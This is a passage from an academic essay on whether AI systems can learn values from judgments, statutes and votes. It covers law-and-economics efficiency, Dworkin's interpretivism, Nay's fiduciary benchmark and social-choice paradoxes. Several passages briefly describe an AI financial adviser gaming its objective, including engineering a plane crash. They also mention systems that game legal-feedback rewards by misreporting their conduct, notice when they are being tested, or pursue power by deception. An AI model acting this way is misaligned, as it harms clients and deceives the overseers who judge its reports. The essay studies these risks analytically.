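On the broad view, courts may have had good reasons that the data do not contain. Niblett and colleagues accept that they cannot refute this, but they found nearly identical cases with opposite outcomes. They also found that at least one judge dissented in 19 per cent of the cases with unusual exceptions, compared with 9 per cent of those with accepted ones. If the unusual exceptions were plainly efficient on the facts, the judges who heard those facts should have disagreed less often.

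For the middle view, Niblett and colleagues sorted exceptions by how many courts accept them, but the majority may be wrong about which ones are efficient. If homeowners rarely understand the contracts they sign, Colorado's rule may be the efficient one, yet its spread to other states would count in the study as a move away from efficiency. Nobody measured what either rule cost builders or homeowners. The study is strong evidence that the courts did not agree on a rule, but weaker evidence that they chose inefficient ones.

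The study also covers only one rule, from the disputed border between contract and tort, and Niblett and colleagues expect courts to agree sooner on less controversial rules. The way disputes reach court distorts many studies of judgments, but it distorts this one less because they recorded the rule each court stated, not who won.

It is harder to say what the findings mean for each mechanism. Property owners brought 71 per cent of the cases, and many were individuals or residents' associations, who are less likely than builders to expect another such dispute. Rubin's model predicts that if only the builders have a lasting interest, precedents will come to favour them, which here means fewer exceptions. The later rise in exceptions doesn't fit that prediction unless someone on the plaintiffs' side also had a lasting interest. Their lawyers may have had one, and Rubin and Martin Bailey argued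 in 1994 that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped modern tort law. Gennaioli and Shleifer predicted only that the law improves on average, so evidence about one rule cannot refute them. But in their model the law improves because judges add relevant new facts, whereas many of these courts revived exceptions that other courts had rejected.

More recent work is no more favourable to the general claim. In *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law*, Sokol (2019) found no general shift to more efficient rules in torts, bankruptcy, patents or corporate law, with antitrust as the exception. He finds the lack of a general shift surprising because judges and law students now learn much more economics.

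### Whether the theory can fit any rule

The study also shows how easily a scholar can find an economic reason for a rule after seeing it. Barring homeowners from suing in tort is efficient if they can protect themselves by contract, but letting them sue is efficient if contracts are too expensive to negotiate. Niblett and colleagues themselves defend one accepted exception, which lets building contractors sue architects, because it saves the two from signing a separate contract. That explanation is plausible, but an efficiency argument against the exception would be plausible too.

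Rubin traces the difficulty to transaction costs, the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements. Whether a rule is efficient often depends on these costs, and nobody has measured them. If Posner misjudged them, some rules he considered efficient are not. Rubin notes that economists in other fields study the process that produces outcomes instead of inspecting each outcome. They show, for example, that competition pushes firms towards efficient prices. The theories of litigation were an attempt to find a similar process for law, but by 1998 Rubin had concluded that they had not explained why the common law would be efficient.

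A defender can reply that a theory can be refuted if it specifies its conditions in advance. Rubin's model predicts efficient rules where both sides have lasting interests and biased rules where only one does, which could be checked against areas of law that differ in who goes to court. The strict and middle views of the economic loss rule were also precise enough to be refuted. But this reply applies only to the precise versions of the theory, which have the weaker record. The broad version survives because an unmeasured cost can always explain a decision that doesn't fit, much as an extra value could explain any decision by the EPA.

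### Efficiency and the distribution of wealth

What counts as efficient depends on what people would pay, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose an airport must send its planes over one of two districts, each with 1,000 households. Households in the rich district would pay $500 each to avoid the noise, and those in the poor district would pay $100 each. The efficient route is over the poor district, even if the noise bothers everyone equally. If the two districts exchanged incomes, the efficient route would change too, even if everyone's sensitivity to noise stayed the same.

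The Hand formula has the same feature. Courts usually measure the loss from an injury partly by lost earnings, so *L* is larger for a surgeon than for a cleaner. The formula may therefore require a precaution where the likely victims are surgeons but not where they are cleaners.

Posner's allies can answer that taxes and benefits help the poor better than noise rules do. Hendren's weights limit this answer. They count each dollar lost by the poor as $1.15 and each dollar lost by the rich as $0.65. In the example, the poor district's loss becomes $115 per household and the rich district's becomes $325, so the planes still fly over the poor. But if poor households would pay $300 to avoid the noise, their loss would count as $345, and the planes should fly over the rich. A court that added up unweighted dollars would still send the planes over the poor, which is wrong even by the standard of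 efficiency once the cost of compensation is included.

Using efficiency to decide who has a right in the first place raises a deeper problem. A poor household that must buy quiet may offer only $100, because that is all it can spare. If it already had a right to quiet, it might refuse to sell for less than $600. The rich district's $500 is more than the first figure but less than the second, so the efficient answer depends on who held the right to begin with. A theory meant to explain how courts assign rights cannot assume that those rights have already been assigned.

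### Is wealth a value?

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should look for the principles that best justify past decisions, attacked the goal itself. In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), he imagined that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2, and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensation. Society is now a dollar wealthier, because the book belongs to the person who would pay more for it. Dworkin denied that the result is better in any respect, even one that fairness to Derek might outweigh. To strengthen the point, he supposed that Derek is poor and sick and would sell the book only to buy medicine, while Amartya is rich and might never read it.

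Dworkin argued that wealth in this sense is not a good at all, though it may be a means to other things. His claim is stronger than the usual complaint that wealth matters less than justice, since people who make that complaint still treat wealth as a good to be traded against others. Anyone who values wealth as a means has to say what it is for, and then show that maximising it is the best way to achieve that.

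In *The Value of Wealth*, Posner (1980) replied to Dworkin and another critic, Anthony Kronman. Part of his wider defence was that a system that rewards wealth also rewards people for serving others, because people in a market usually grow rich by producing what others want. Here Posner defends wealth as a means, and so concedes some of Dworkin's point. His argument also applies better to wealth from voluntary trade than to wealth that a tyrant reassigns.

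Posner's other main argument, from the same period, was that people consent in advance to efficient rules. A person who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, because he accepted the risk. Suppose each driver pays $900 a year for insurance under a rule that makes drivers liable only for accidents they cause negligently, and $1,000 under a rule that makes them liable for every accident they cause. Some victims will get nothing under the first rule, but every driver saves $100 a year and may reasonably prefer it.

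Dworkin answered that nobody had actually consented, and that showing people would have consented doesn't change that. The argument from consent is also weaker when people know which side of a dispute they will be on. A pedestrian who doesn't own a car gains nothing from cheaper car insurance and still bears the risk of an accident without compensation. Households under a flight path are in a similar position.

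By 1990 Posner no longer defended wealth maximisation as a complete theory of justice, though he still recommended it to judges in common-law cases. This change does not affect his description of the common law, since judges could have been promoting efficiency even if they should not have been. But the change matters to anyone who wants to use that description to train an AI system, because the system would pursue efficiency as well as describe it.

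### What a learner would acquire

An AI system that took efficiency as the common law's objective would learn a procedure more than a set of values. It would add up what people are willing to pay for each outcome and choose the outcome with the largest total. Judgments rarely state how much a victim would have paid to avoid the injury, so the system would have to get the prices from elsewhere. It would also need an outside source for the starting distribution of rights and incomes.

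For accidents between businesses, this might do little harm. A system with this objective would give barge owners sensible advice on when to hire an attendant, and both sides could adjust their contracts to it. The trouble would come from applying the objective more widely, which is the main reason to infer one. If the same system managed a hospital's waiting list, it would offer the next bed to the patient willing to pay the most. Courts that applied the Hand formula to barges did not have to decide whether hospital beds should go to the highest bidder. Nor did anyone else decide this if efficient rules emerged from litigation between railways and insurers.

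## Learning from the reasons that legal texts give

Landes and Posner based their theory on how judges decided cases, and they set aside most of what the judges wrote. The tax schedules and rankings of households that some economists work with contain no explanations, but judges usually have to explain their decisions, and legislators often state a statute's purpose in its opening lines. An AI system could learn from these reasons as well as from the outcomes.

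The reasons a court gives can distinguish between explanations that fit the same outcome. Suppose a court makes a barge owner pay for a sinking. The judge may write that an attendant would have cost less than the expected loss, or that the owner had promised his customers to keep someone on board. A researcher who records only who won will treat the two judgments as identical. But a later owner who made no such promise and could have hired an attendant cheaply would lose under the first judgment and win under the second.

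Legal reasons rarely quantify trade-offs, however. A judge who writes that safety outweighs convenience seldom says by how much. The votes on the 65 mph limit yielded a price for safety, but not the reasons behind it. A system can learn principles and relevant considerations from judgments, but it still needs outcomes to learn how much each consideration counts.

### A murderer's inheritance

In 1880, Francis Palmer of New York made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Two years later, Elmer poisoned Francis because he feared that Francis would change the will. A court convicted Elmer of murder, and the daughters sued to stop him from inheriting. New York's statute on wills set out how to make and revoke a will but did not cover heirs who killed the person who made it.

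In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the state's highest court ruled against Elmer. Judge Earl wrote for the majority that the legislature could not have meant to reward a murderer, and that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judge Gray dissented, arguing that the legislature had specified exactly how to revoke a will, and that judges should not add to the punishment the criminal law had already set for Elmer.

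Dworkin used *Riggs* to show how judges reason from principles. A rule, such as the requirement that a will have two witnesses, settles any case it applies to. A principle only counts in favour of a result, and other principles can outweigh it. The law sometimes lets people profit from a wrong. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough can gain a right to keep crossing it. Dworkin thought such examples limit the principle in *Riggs*, that people should not profit from their own wrongs, without refuting it.

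His method for finding principles, which he set out most fully in his 1986 book *Law's Empire*, has two tests. An interpretation must fit enough of the past decisions to count as a reading of them at all. Among the interpretations that fit, the interpreter chooses the one that gives the record its best moral justification. *Riggs* leaves at least two candidates:

- Courts follow the text of a statute unless that would let someone profit from a serious crime.
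- Courts follow the text of a statute whatever the result.

Earlier decisions about ordinary wills fit both candidates, because they did not involve heirs who had killed. Earl cited a case in which the US Supreme Court had written that a man could not collect insurance on the life of someone he had murdered. This supports the first candidate, but a defender of the second can answer that an insurance policy is a contract, not a statute. The interpreter then has to ask whether a legal system is better if people can rely on the exact words of its statutes or if its courts refuse to help murderers, a question on which Dworkin sided with Earl.

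### How much the interpreter adds

Legal positivists object that the last step takes the interpreter outside the law. They hold that the law's content depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, and not on what would be morally best. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites the positivist H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that courts must balance competing interests when rules and precedents do not settle a case. On this view, existing law did not settle *Riggs*, so the judges had to make a choice. A reader who values predictability and a reader who is revolted by murder will draw different principles from the same New York judgments, and each will believe that the judgments already contained that principle.

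Dworkin replied that Earl and Gray disagreed about what the law already required, and that neither wrote as if it left the case undecided. He also argued that the record limits what an interpreter can find. A judge who thinks all inheritance is unjust cannot find that principle in centuries of decisions enforcing wills. Following the literal text needs a moral justification too, so Gray's reading depends on a value as much as Earl's does.

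These replies defend judges better than they defend a researcher. A judge must decide the case and has the authority to do so, but a researcher who finds two principles that fit equally well can report both. Dworkin accepted that more than one interpretation may survive the test of fit. If the researcher lets her sense of justice break the tie, she adds a value of her own to the result. An AI system's sense of justice would have to come from earlier training, so its developers would have to supply some of the values they wanted to infer from the record. Caputo notes that values play a greater role when a new case differs in important ways from the precedents. Those are the cases for which developers most need guidance.

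The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to do without general principles. *Riggs* shows why this is attractive. One person may think that Elmer does not deserve the money, and another that letting him have it would tempt other heirs, but they can agree that he should not get it. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes how, on Sunstein's account, such decisions become fixed points, and courts decide new cases by comparing them with the old ones. People with incompatible philosophies can then live under the same law. But courts still have to decide which old case the new one resembles. Elmer is like the killer who claims insurance money if the crime matters most, but like any other heir if the validity of the will matters most. Choosing between these comparisons requires a judgment about what matters, so the decision still depends on the interpreter's values.

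### Standards as compressed guidance

Nay's programme starts from the more practical problem that developers, like lawmakers, cannot write instructions for every situation. Hart, as quoted by Caputo, blamed lawmakers' "relative ignorance of fact", since they do not know which situations will arise, and their "relative indeterminacy of aim", since they have not decided what they would want in all of them.

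In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) imagines an AI financial adviser whose client tells it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. The system takes enormous risks, so its designers change the goal to maximising the probability of a comfortable minimum. It then buys assets that are worth a lot on paper but lose their value when she tries to sell them. A more capable version might bet against shares that would fall after a plane crash, then cause the crash. Nay proposes that the client also tell the system to serve as her fiduciary, instead of adding a separate rule against each of these strategies.

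A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interests, such as a trustee or a lawyer. Fiduciary duty is a standard, a general requirement whose meaning courts work out case by case. "Drive reasonably" is also a standard, while "drive no faster than 65 mph" is a rule. A standard is brief, but an AI system that had learned from court decisions applying it could fill in much of what a client's instructions left out.

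According to Nay, rules take people a lot of work to write but little to follow, while standards take a lot of work to follow because nobody can be sure what a court will decide. Nay argues that AI reverses this for standards, which take an AI system a lot of work to learn but little to apply in new situations. The uncertainty remains, though, since the system can only predict what a court would decide.

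Language models already learn from legal texts in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, whose datasets include large collections of judgments, legislation and legal treatises, according to Kolt and colleagues. Nay wants to use such texts in the later stages too. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the system is trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. In Nay's version, reinforcement learning with legal feedback, the reward for an action would depend on how courts have judged similar conduct. Nay prefers this to the opinions of hired raters because a court can settle a disagreement about the law.

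### The fiduciary experiment of 2023

Nay turned court opinions into test items to find out whether language models understood fiduciary duty. He began with more than 18,000 opinions that mentioned a breach of the duty, issued by US federal district courts and state courts between 2018 and 2022, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then divided each opinion into steps made up of a situation, an action and a "legal reward", meaning the court's view of the action. The model also filtered out opinions that seemed uninformative, which left just over 500, with a median of seven steps each.

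One opinion concerned M&T Bank's employee retirement plan. In one step, the situation is that the plan had not used its bargaining power to get the cheapest class of shares. The action is that the bank left employees in more expensive funds with identical management, and the reward is negative.

Nay gave three OpenAI models the situation and the action and asked them to predict the reward, answering "positive", "negative" or "unsure". He tested them only on steps where the reward was positive or negative. The two rewards were about equally common, so a model that always answered "positive" would have been right about half the time.

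| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model was more confident |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | gave no confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 78% | 81% |

Nay concluded that models were beginning to understand the standard and would probably continue to improve. The improvement is large, but the lowest score is hard to interpret. An answer of "unsure" always counted as wrong, so curie may have scored below 50 per cent because it often answered "unsure" or could not follow the instructions, regardless of what it had learned about fiduciaries.

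The higher scores may also overstate what the models knew. In another step from the M&T Bank case, the action is that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", so a reader who knew no law could guess that the court disapproved. Three of the six steps from this case begin with what the employees alleged, so the label may reflect their accusation more than the court's finding. And text-davinci-003, which got the highest score, had written the test items. Nay called the results provisional and said that paralegals were checking the data.

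The more serious problem for learning from reasons is that the test items include what happened and whether the court approved, but not why. Nay also instructed the model to drop much of the surrounding text, including discussion of other cases. The experiment therefore tested whether models could predict outcomes, even though the programme is appealing because judges explain their decisions.

The three models are far out of date, so their scores don't show how well current systems would perform. In 2026 Kolt and colleagues reported that people were using AI, with varying reliability, to interpret contracts, research statutes and make judicial decisions. Researchers had also moved beyond bar exams to randomised trials with human subjects. But a model can get better at legal tasks without its answers matching the values in the legal record any more closely.

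### Whose views a model's legal answers resemble

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases to study where models' opinions on legal disputes come from. The cases covered subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, and political scientists had already asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each one. In one case, the Court ruled that New York could not restrict religious gatherings as it had during the Covid-19 pandemic. Of the respondents, 53.6 per cent agreed with the ruling, including 77.4 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats.

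Xu and colleagues asked eight language models the same questions, 30 times per case, with six wordings. They then searched five large collections of training text for documents about each case. For a case on lethal injection, they found 206 documents in the Dolma collection. A language model, Llama3-70B, rated each document from 1 to 5 on how strongly it supported the Court's decision.

The clearest result comes from two versions of OLMo, the only models in the study known to have trained on exactly the text examined. Their answers correlated with the leanings of that text at 0.57 and 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Both versions and GPT-4o matched three of the text collections significantly more closely than they matched the human groups. Most of the models' answers did not correlate significantly with public opinion.

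The pattern did not hold for every model. Llama3-70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with an approximation of its training text and at 0.48 with the views of Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An older model, T0, correlated significantly only with the general public. Llama3-70B also rated the documents, so its leanings may have affected the leanings it measured in the text. As a check, people rated 80 of the documents, and their ratings correlated with Llama3-70B's at 0.68.

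The study covered only 32 cases and included no experiment that changed the training text, so it cannot prove that the text caused the answers. Still, it gives developers reason to doubt that a model will learn the courts' values simply because its training data include judgments. Those data also include news articles, arguments and other writing about the same disputes. Developers who want the legal record to influence a model more than the surrounding commentary does would have to train for that deliberately, as Nay proposes.

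### Legal reasoning as a method for AI

More recent work draws on how lawyers reason more than on the values in the law. Caputo argues that language models already resemble judges, because both look for patterns, judges in precedent and models in training data. When several answers fit, both need some other way to choose between them, which for a model can be a set of written principles.

Caputo's main example is Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic. Instead of human raters, a second AI system compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better follows a written "constitution". Anthropic's first constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version no longer incorporates such texts.

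The parallel with Dworkin is incomplete. His judge must find principles in past decisions and reject attractive ones that don't fit those decisions. Anthropic's staff wrote the principles themselves, and nothing in the training data could have ruled one out. Constitutional AI is therefore closer to passing a statute and having a machine interpret it. Kolt and colleagues doubt that current systems can do the moral reasoning that Dworkin's method requires, although they expect this to improve.

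A written constitution still needs interpretation. Kolt and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by He and co-authors that draws on statutory interpretation to help with ambiguous principles. Lawyers use rules of thumb called canons. Under one canon, a general word at the end of a list covers only things similar to the items before it. If a developer tells a system not to help people obtain "guns, bombs and other weapons", this canon suggests that the system may still help someone obtain a kitchen knife. Canons make interpretation more consistent and easier to check, but they cannot show whether the developer was right to draw the line there. Lawyers can also often find another canon that supports the opposite reading.

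A team at the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI, has worked on collections of example cases that experts have judged, so that an AI system can compare new requests with them. Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, connects this to Sunstein's idea of reasoning by analogy. The experts don't have to agree on a theory, but the collection records the views of whoever the team selected. Unlike a court's precedents, it doesn't record a public institution's decisions.

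Boeglin comes closer to using the law itself. He describes it as a coach that AI systems can imitate, and thinks statutes and judgments are well suited to machine learning. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on 30 May 2027, and the only suitable room costs $1,000 because of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The user may want to see the race, or may be happy with a cheaper room in nearby Indianapolis. Boeglin argues that the law's default terms and standard of reasonableness would help the system weigh the instruction against the user's past bookings and normal commercial practice. The law would also stop it from blackmailing the hotelier for a discount. Most of this helps the system work out what the user wants, and the part that concerns society's values is largely prohibitions.

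### Knowing the law and following it

Critics of Nay's programme object that a system can understand the law without caring about it. A successful fraudster may know the law of fraud better than most honest people. The critics add that any very capable AI system will learn the law anyway, so ignorance of it was never the main danger. Nay's results support this second point, because the scores rose from 27 to 78 per cent between OpenAI's general-purpose models, none of which Nay had trained on fiduciary duty.

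Nay accepts part of the objection. He writes that legal knowledge could be enough to align powerful AI systems with society if they do not learn to seek power by deception. If they do, other techniques would have to remove that tendency, and developers would still need the law to specify what the systems should pursue. This is a reasonable defence of the law as a source of goals, but it does not address the harder problem of how to remove the tendency.

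Reinforcement learning with legal feedback goes further by rewarding actions instead of correct answers about actions. But the system would learn whatever earned the reward, as the robot hand did when it learned to look as if it were grasping the ball. An AI financial adviser whose reward depends on a written account of its conduct might learn to write accounts that a court would approve of, whatever it had actually done.

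Researchers could test for this by giving a system a quiz on fiduciary duty and then a simulated portfolio to manage, with a hidden commission on bad investments. Kolt and colleagues say that existing tests mostly measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks and seldom check whether they obey the law during other work, such as writing advertisements without fraudulent claims. They also cite evidence that systems sometimes recognise when they are being tested. A good result in the simulation would be encouraging but would not guarantee the same behaviour with a real client.

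### Reasons written after the decision

A judge may decide a case out of sympathy, political conviction or instinct and only then look for reasons that a higher court will accept. A sceptic could say that the majority in *Riggs* was appalled by Elmer and then found a maxim to justify ruling against him. Agencies can have similar incentives. Before 1987 the EPA weighed costs when it set limits on toxic air pollutants, although the statute did not allow it to. An agency in that position has a motive to write only about safety. A system that learned from such explanations would miss the weight the agency gave to cost, which economists could infer from its decisions.

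One reply is that reasons constrain later decisions even if they did not cause the first one. After *Riggs*, a lawyer could quote Earl's maxim against an heir whom the judges liked. Kolt and colleagues point out that in American administrative law the legality of a decision depends on the reasons the agency gave for it, which makes officials easier to hold to account. Officials also tend to offer reasons they expect others to accept, so even an insincere reason is evidence of which values people consider respectable, though not of how much weight those values carry.

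Written reasons constrain judges' decisions to varying degrees. In the American construction disputes over the economic loss rule, researchers found nearly identical cases with opposite outcomes. A developer can test how far to trust written reasons by checking whether the considerations judges cite predict their later decisions. If judges regularly cite fairness to tenants but the size of the landlord's loss better predicts their decisions, the written reasons are a poor training target.

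A system trained on rationalisations may also learn to rationalise. After reading thousands of well-argued opinions on both sides of similar disputes, it could learn to defend whichever result it had already reached. Caputo cites research suggesting that human feedback may discourage models from explaining their answers faithfully. The reasons such a system gave would be weak evidence of its values.

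### When AI helps to write the record

The last objection is that legal records may become weaker evidence of what people value. If judges and legislators use AI to draft their texts, and developers train new systems on those texts, the new systems will partly learn from earlier systems.

Suppose human judges are evenly split between two readings of a statute. An AI drafting tool learns from past judgments but chooses the first reading ten percentage points more often than it appears in them. The tool drafts half of all new judgments, and judges sign its drafts unchanged. In the first round, the tool chooses the first reading 60 per cent of the time and judges writing their own judgments choose it 50 per cent of the time, so it appears in 55 per cent of all new judgments. A new tool trained on that round chooses it 65 per cent of the time, which raises the overall share to 57.5 per cent.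 With further rounds of retraining, the share levels off at 60 per cent. If the tool drafts 80 per cent of judgments instead of half, the share levels off at 90 per cent.

A researcher who studied the later judgments would infer a strong preference for the first reading, even though no human judge had changed her mind. The example assumes that judges who write their own opinions ignore the new precedents. Real judges follow precedent, so their decisions would shift too.

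Law clerks have long drafted opinions for judges, who can change a draft before signing it. But clerks have different backgrounds and biases, and some of those biases cancel out. A widely used AI tool would repeat the same bias in thousands of judgments. Caputo suggests that a single AI reviewer might apply a principle more consistently than a group of people. That consistency may be an advantage in training, but in a legal record it would make one developer's mistake look like a consensus.

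Governments could allow only people to write laws and judgments, but this would be hard to enforce when AI already helps with legal research. Courts could disclose which passages AI had drafted, so that developers could leave them out of the training data. Even then, a judge who wrote every word herself might have taken her view of the case from an AI summary. Developers could avoid the problem by training only on judgments that predate such tools, but their systems would then learn nothing from later changes in the law.

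## Whether an institution has a single objective

Most institutional records are the work of several people. A panel of judges decides an appeal, and hundreds of legislators vote on a tax bill. The methods for inferring values treat such a group as one person with one set of priorities. But a group can lack consistent priorities even if every member has them. A researcher who fits a single objective to the group's decisions may therefore infer an objective that the group never held.

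### A legislature that votes in a circle

Suppose a three-member legislature has $90 million to spend. One bill would buy crash barriers, another would build clinics, and a third would cut taxes.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Barriers | Clinics | Tax cut |
| Ben | Clinics | Tax cut | Barriers |
| Cleo | Tax cut | Barriers | Clinics |

Ana and Cleo prefer barriers to clinics, Ana and Ben prefer clinics to the tax cut, and Ben and Cleo prefer the tax cut to barriers. Each bill therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. Political scientists call this a voting cycle.

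Suppose the members vote between two bills, then between the winner and the third. If they start with clinics and the tax cut, clinics win but then lose to barriers. If they start with barriers and clinics, barriers win but then lose to the tax cut. The bill left for the second vote always wins, so if Ana sets the order, she will leave barriers until last.

A researcher would then find two recorded votes, in which clinics beat the tax cut and barriers beat clinics. Both fit a single ranking, with barriers first, clinics second and the tax cut third, which is Ana's ranking. A vote between barriers and the tax cut would have exposed the cycle, but the legislature never held one. If Cleo later sets the order of votes for a similar choice, the researcher will find Cleo's ranking and conclude that the legislature's values have changed, although no member has changed her mind.

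Members can try to prevent this by voting strategically, but the order still decides the result. Under Ana's order, Ben can see that clinics will lose to barriers, so he votes in the first round for the tax cut, which goes on to win. But Ana can respond by putting clinics last. Cleo then has to vote for barriers over her own favourite, the tax cut, to stop clinics from winning, so barriers win.

If three members each chose one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. Real opinions are not random, and the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that most of the famous historical examples of cycles were mistaken.

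Cycles don't arise if legislators disagree along a single dimension. A legislator whose ideal speed limit is 55 mph will usually prefer 65 to 75, and one whose ideal is 75 will usually prefer 65 to 55. If everybody's preferences have this shape, the middle member's ideal beats every alternative, and the legislature acts as if it had that member's objective. It is therefore fairly safe to assume a single objective for one vote on a speed limit.

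The assumption that an institution has a single objective is less safe for taxes, because a tax schedule divides money among many groups. Suppose three members, each representing one income group, decide by majority vote how to share $300 million of tax relief. A division of 150, 150 and 0 loses to one of 0, 200 and 100, which the second and third members prefer. That loses to 100, 0 and 200, which loses to the original division. The welfare weights that a researcher infers from the final division would reflect whichever majority formed last.

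### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better voting rule could avoid such problems. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he considered rules that turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the group's ranking is always complete and consistent. If the group ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, it ranks *x* at least as high as *z*.
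- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all four conditions when a finite group of two or more members has three or more options.

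A group can still be consistent under the theorem. Majority voting works well for many combinations of rankings, such as those on speed limits. But a researcher cannot assume that a group's votes reflect one consistent ranking just because its members are sensible and its voting rule is fair.

Some groups avoid cycles by giving up the third condition. Suppose each member gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. Barriers, clinics and the tax cut then get three points each. If the group drops the tax cut and each member gives one point to whichever remaining option she prefers, barriers beat clinics two to one. A researcher who inferred from the three-way vote that the group valued barriers and clinics equally would mispredict the two-way vote.

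The theorem also does not rule out a social welfare function. Arrow's rules use only rankings, but a social welfare function can also use the size of each person's gain. If barriers would help Ana far more than they would harm Ben, adding up gains and losses can produce a decision without a cycle. But a vote does not record how much anyone cares, so a researcher needs another source for the sizes of the gains.

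### A court that contradicts itself

Judges can disagree in a way that makes a court's reasons conflict with its verdict. Suppose a barge has sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the owner must pay only if an attendant was worth the cost and would have prevented the sinking. Three judges hear the case:

| | Was an attendant worth the cost? | Would an attendant have prevented the sinking? | Must the owner pay? |
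|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the judges thinks each condition holds, yet a majority also thinks the owner doesn't have to pay. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager named this the doctrinal paradox. An AI system trained only on verdicts would conclude that such an owner doesn't have to pay, while one trained on the majority's findings on each condition would conclude that he does. A system trained on both would need to assume a further condition to explain the verdict, though none of the judges believed there was one.

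The US Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), over a murder conviction that rested partly on a confession. Five of the nine justices thought the confession was coerced, but one of the five thought the error had made no difference to the trial. If each justice had voted on their own view of the whole case, only four would have voted to overturn the conviction. Justice Kennedy did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding that it was and cast the fifth vote to overturn, so a researcher who inferred his values from that vote would get them wrong.

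In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group must judge at least two issues and a conclusion that depends on them. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, gives all members equal influence, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question.

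### Congress as a "they"

Judges often interpret a statute by asking what the legislature intended, as Judge Earl did when he denied Elmer Palmer his inheritance. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle objected in a 1992 article that "legislative intent" is an oxymoron, because Congress is a "they" and not an "it". Its members vote for the same bill for different reasons. Many other bills might have beaten the one that passed, and the result depends partly on who controlled the agenda.

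His argument is strongest on questions that divide the members. If every legislator in New York would have refused to let murderers inherit from their victims, no order of voting could have produced a majority for letting them inherit, and Earl could reasonably speak of what the legislature wanted. There is no such agreement on how much to spend to save a life.

Bargaining creates another gap between a statute and its supporters' values. Suppose a dam would bring $9 million of benefits to one district and cost each of three districts $4 million. Two of the three districts' legislators would vote against it. A harbour in a second district, with the same costs and benefits, would also fail. If the projects' two supporters combine them in one bill, their districts gain $1 million each, the third loses $8 million, and the bill passes by two votes to one. A researcher would find a legislature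 that willingly paid $12 million for a dam worth $9 million, although a majority opposed the dam.

Vote trades can also stretch over years, as when one member supports a dam now in return for another member's vote on a harbour later. Someone who studied only the harbour vote would wrongly conclude that the second member favoured the harbour.

In courts, precedent can make the order of cases matter as much as the order of votes. Suppose three judges rank three rules of liability the way Ana, Ben and Cleo ranked their bills, so that each rule loses to one of the others by majority vote. An early dispute makes the judges choose between two of the rules. A later dispute raises the third, and the judges follow precedent by not reconsidering the rule they rejected. The last rule to come up prevails, though nobody chose the order of the cases. The preference inferred from these decisions would depend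 on which dispute arose first.

### The values of Dutch political parties

A political party may have a more coherent objective than a legislature, because its members chose to join people with similar aims. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, tried to recover each party's objective separately. This was possible because CPB, a non-partisan government agency, has calculated the effects of the parties' programmes before every Dutch national election since 1986. The parties volunteer detailed tax and benefit plans, and the published results prevent them from promising benefits as if they cost nothing.

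The economists applied the inverse-optimum method to four parties' plans for the 2002 election, assuming that each plan was the tax system that best served the party's aims. They used data on 29,229 employees and CPB's estimates of how people respond to taxes. The parties had the same estimates, so the economists had to guess less about what each party believed than economists who studied France or the United States.

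| Party | Main proposals | Change in weights from the existing tax system | Change in the variance of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists (left) | Top rate of 72% above €213,358, higher benefits for people out of work | Higher for people out of work and near the middle, lower at the top | 14% |
| Labour (centre-left) | Withdraw a tax credit for workers as earnings rise | Lower at the top | 2–3% |
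| Christian Democrats (centre-right) | More support aimed at low-income families | Lower in the middle | 5% |
| Conservative-liberals (right) | Cut the top rate by 3 points | Higher at the top | 2–3% |

The last column measures how far each party's weights departed from those implied by the existing tax system. The left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich, as their speeches would suggest. Yet all four parties gave the most weight to people with middle incomes, and Jacobs and colleagues considered the parties' similarities more striking than their differences. The preference for the middle over the working poor remained when the economists raised or lowered all the responses to taxes by half.

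These results could support the premise that an institution has a single objective. If rival parties have nearly the same weights, it may not matter much which one writes the law. The Netherlands had six governments between 2001 and 2011, yet marginal tax rates barely changed.

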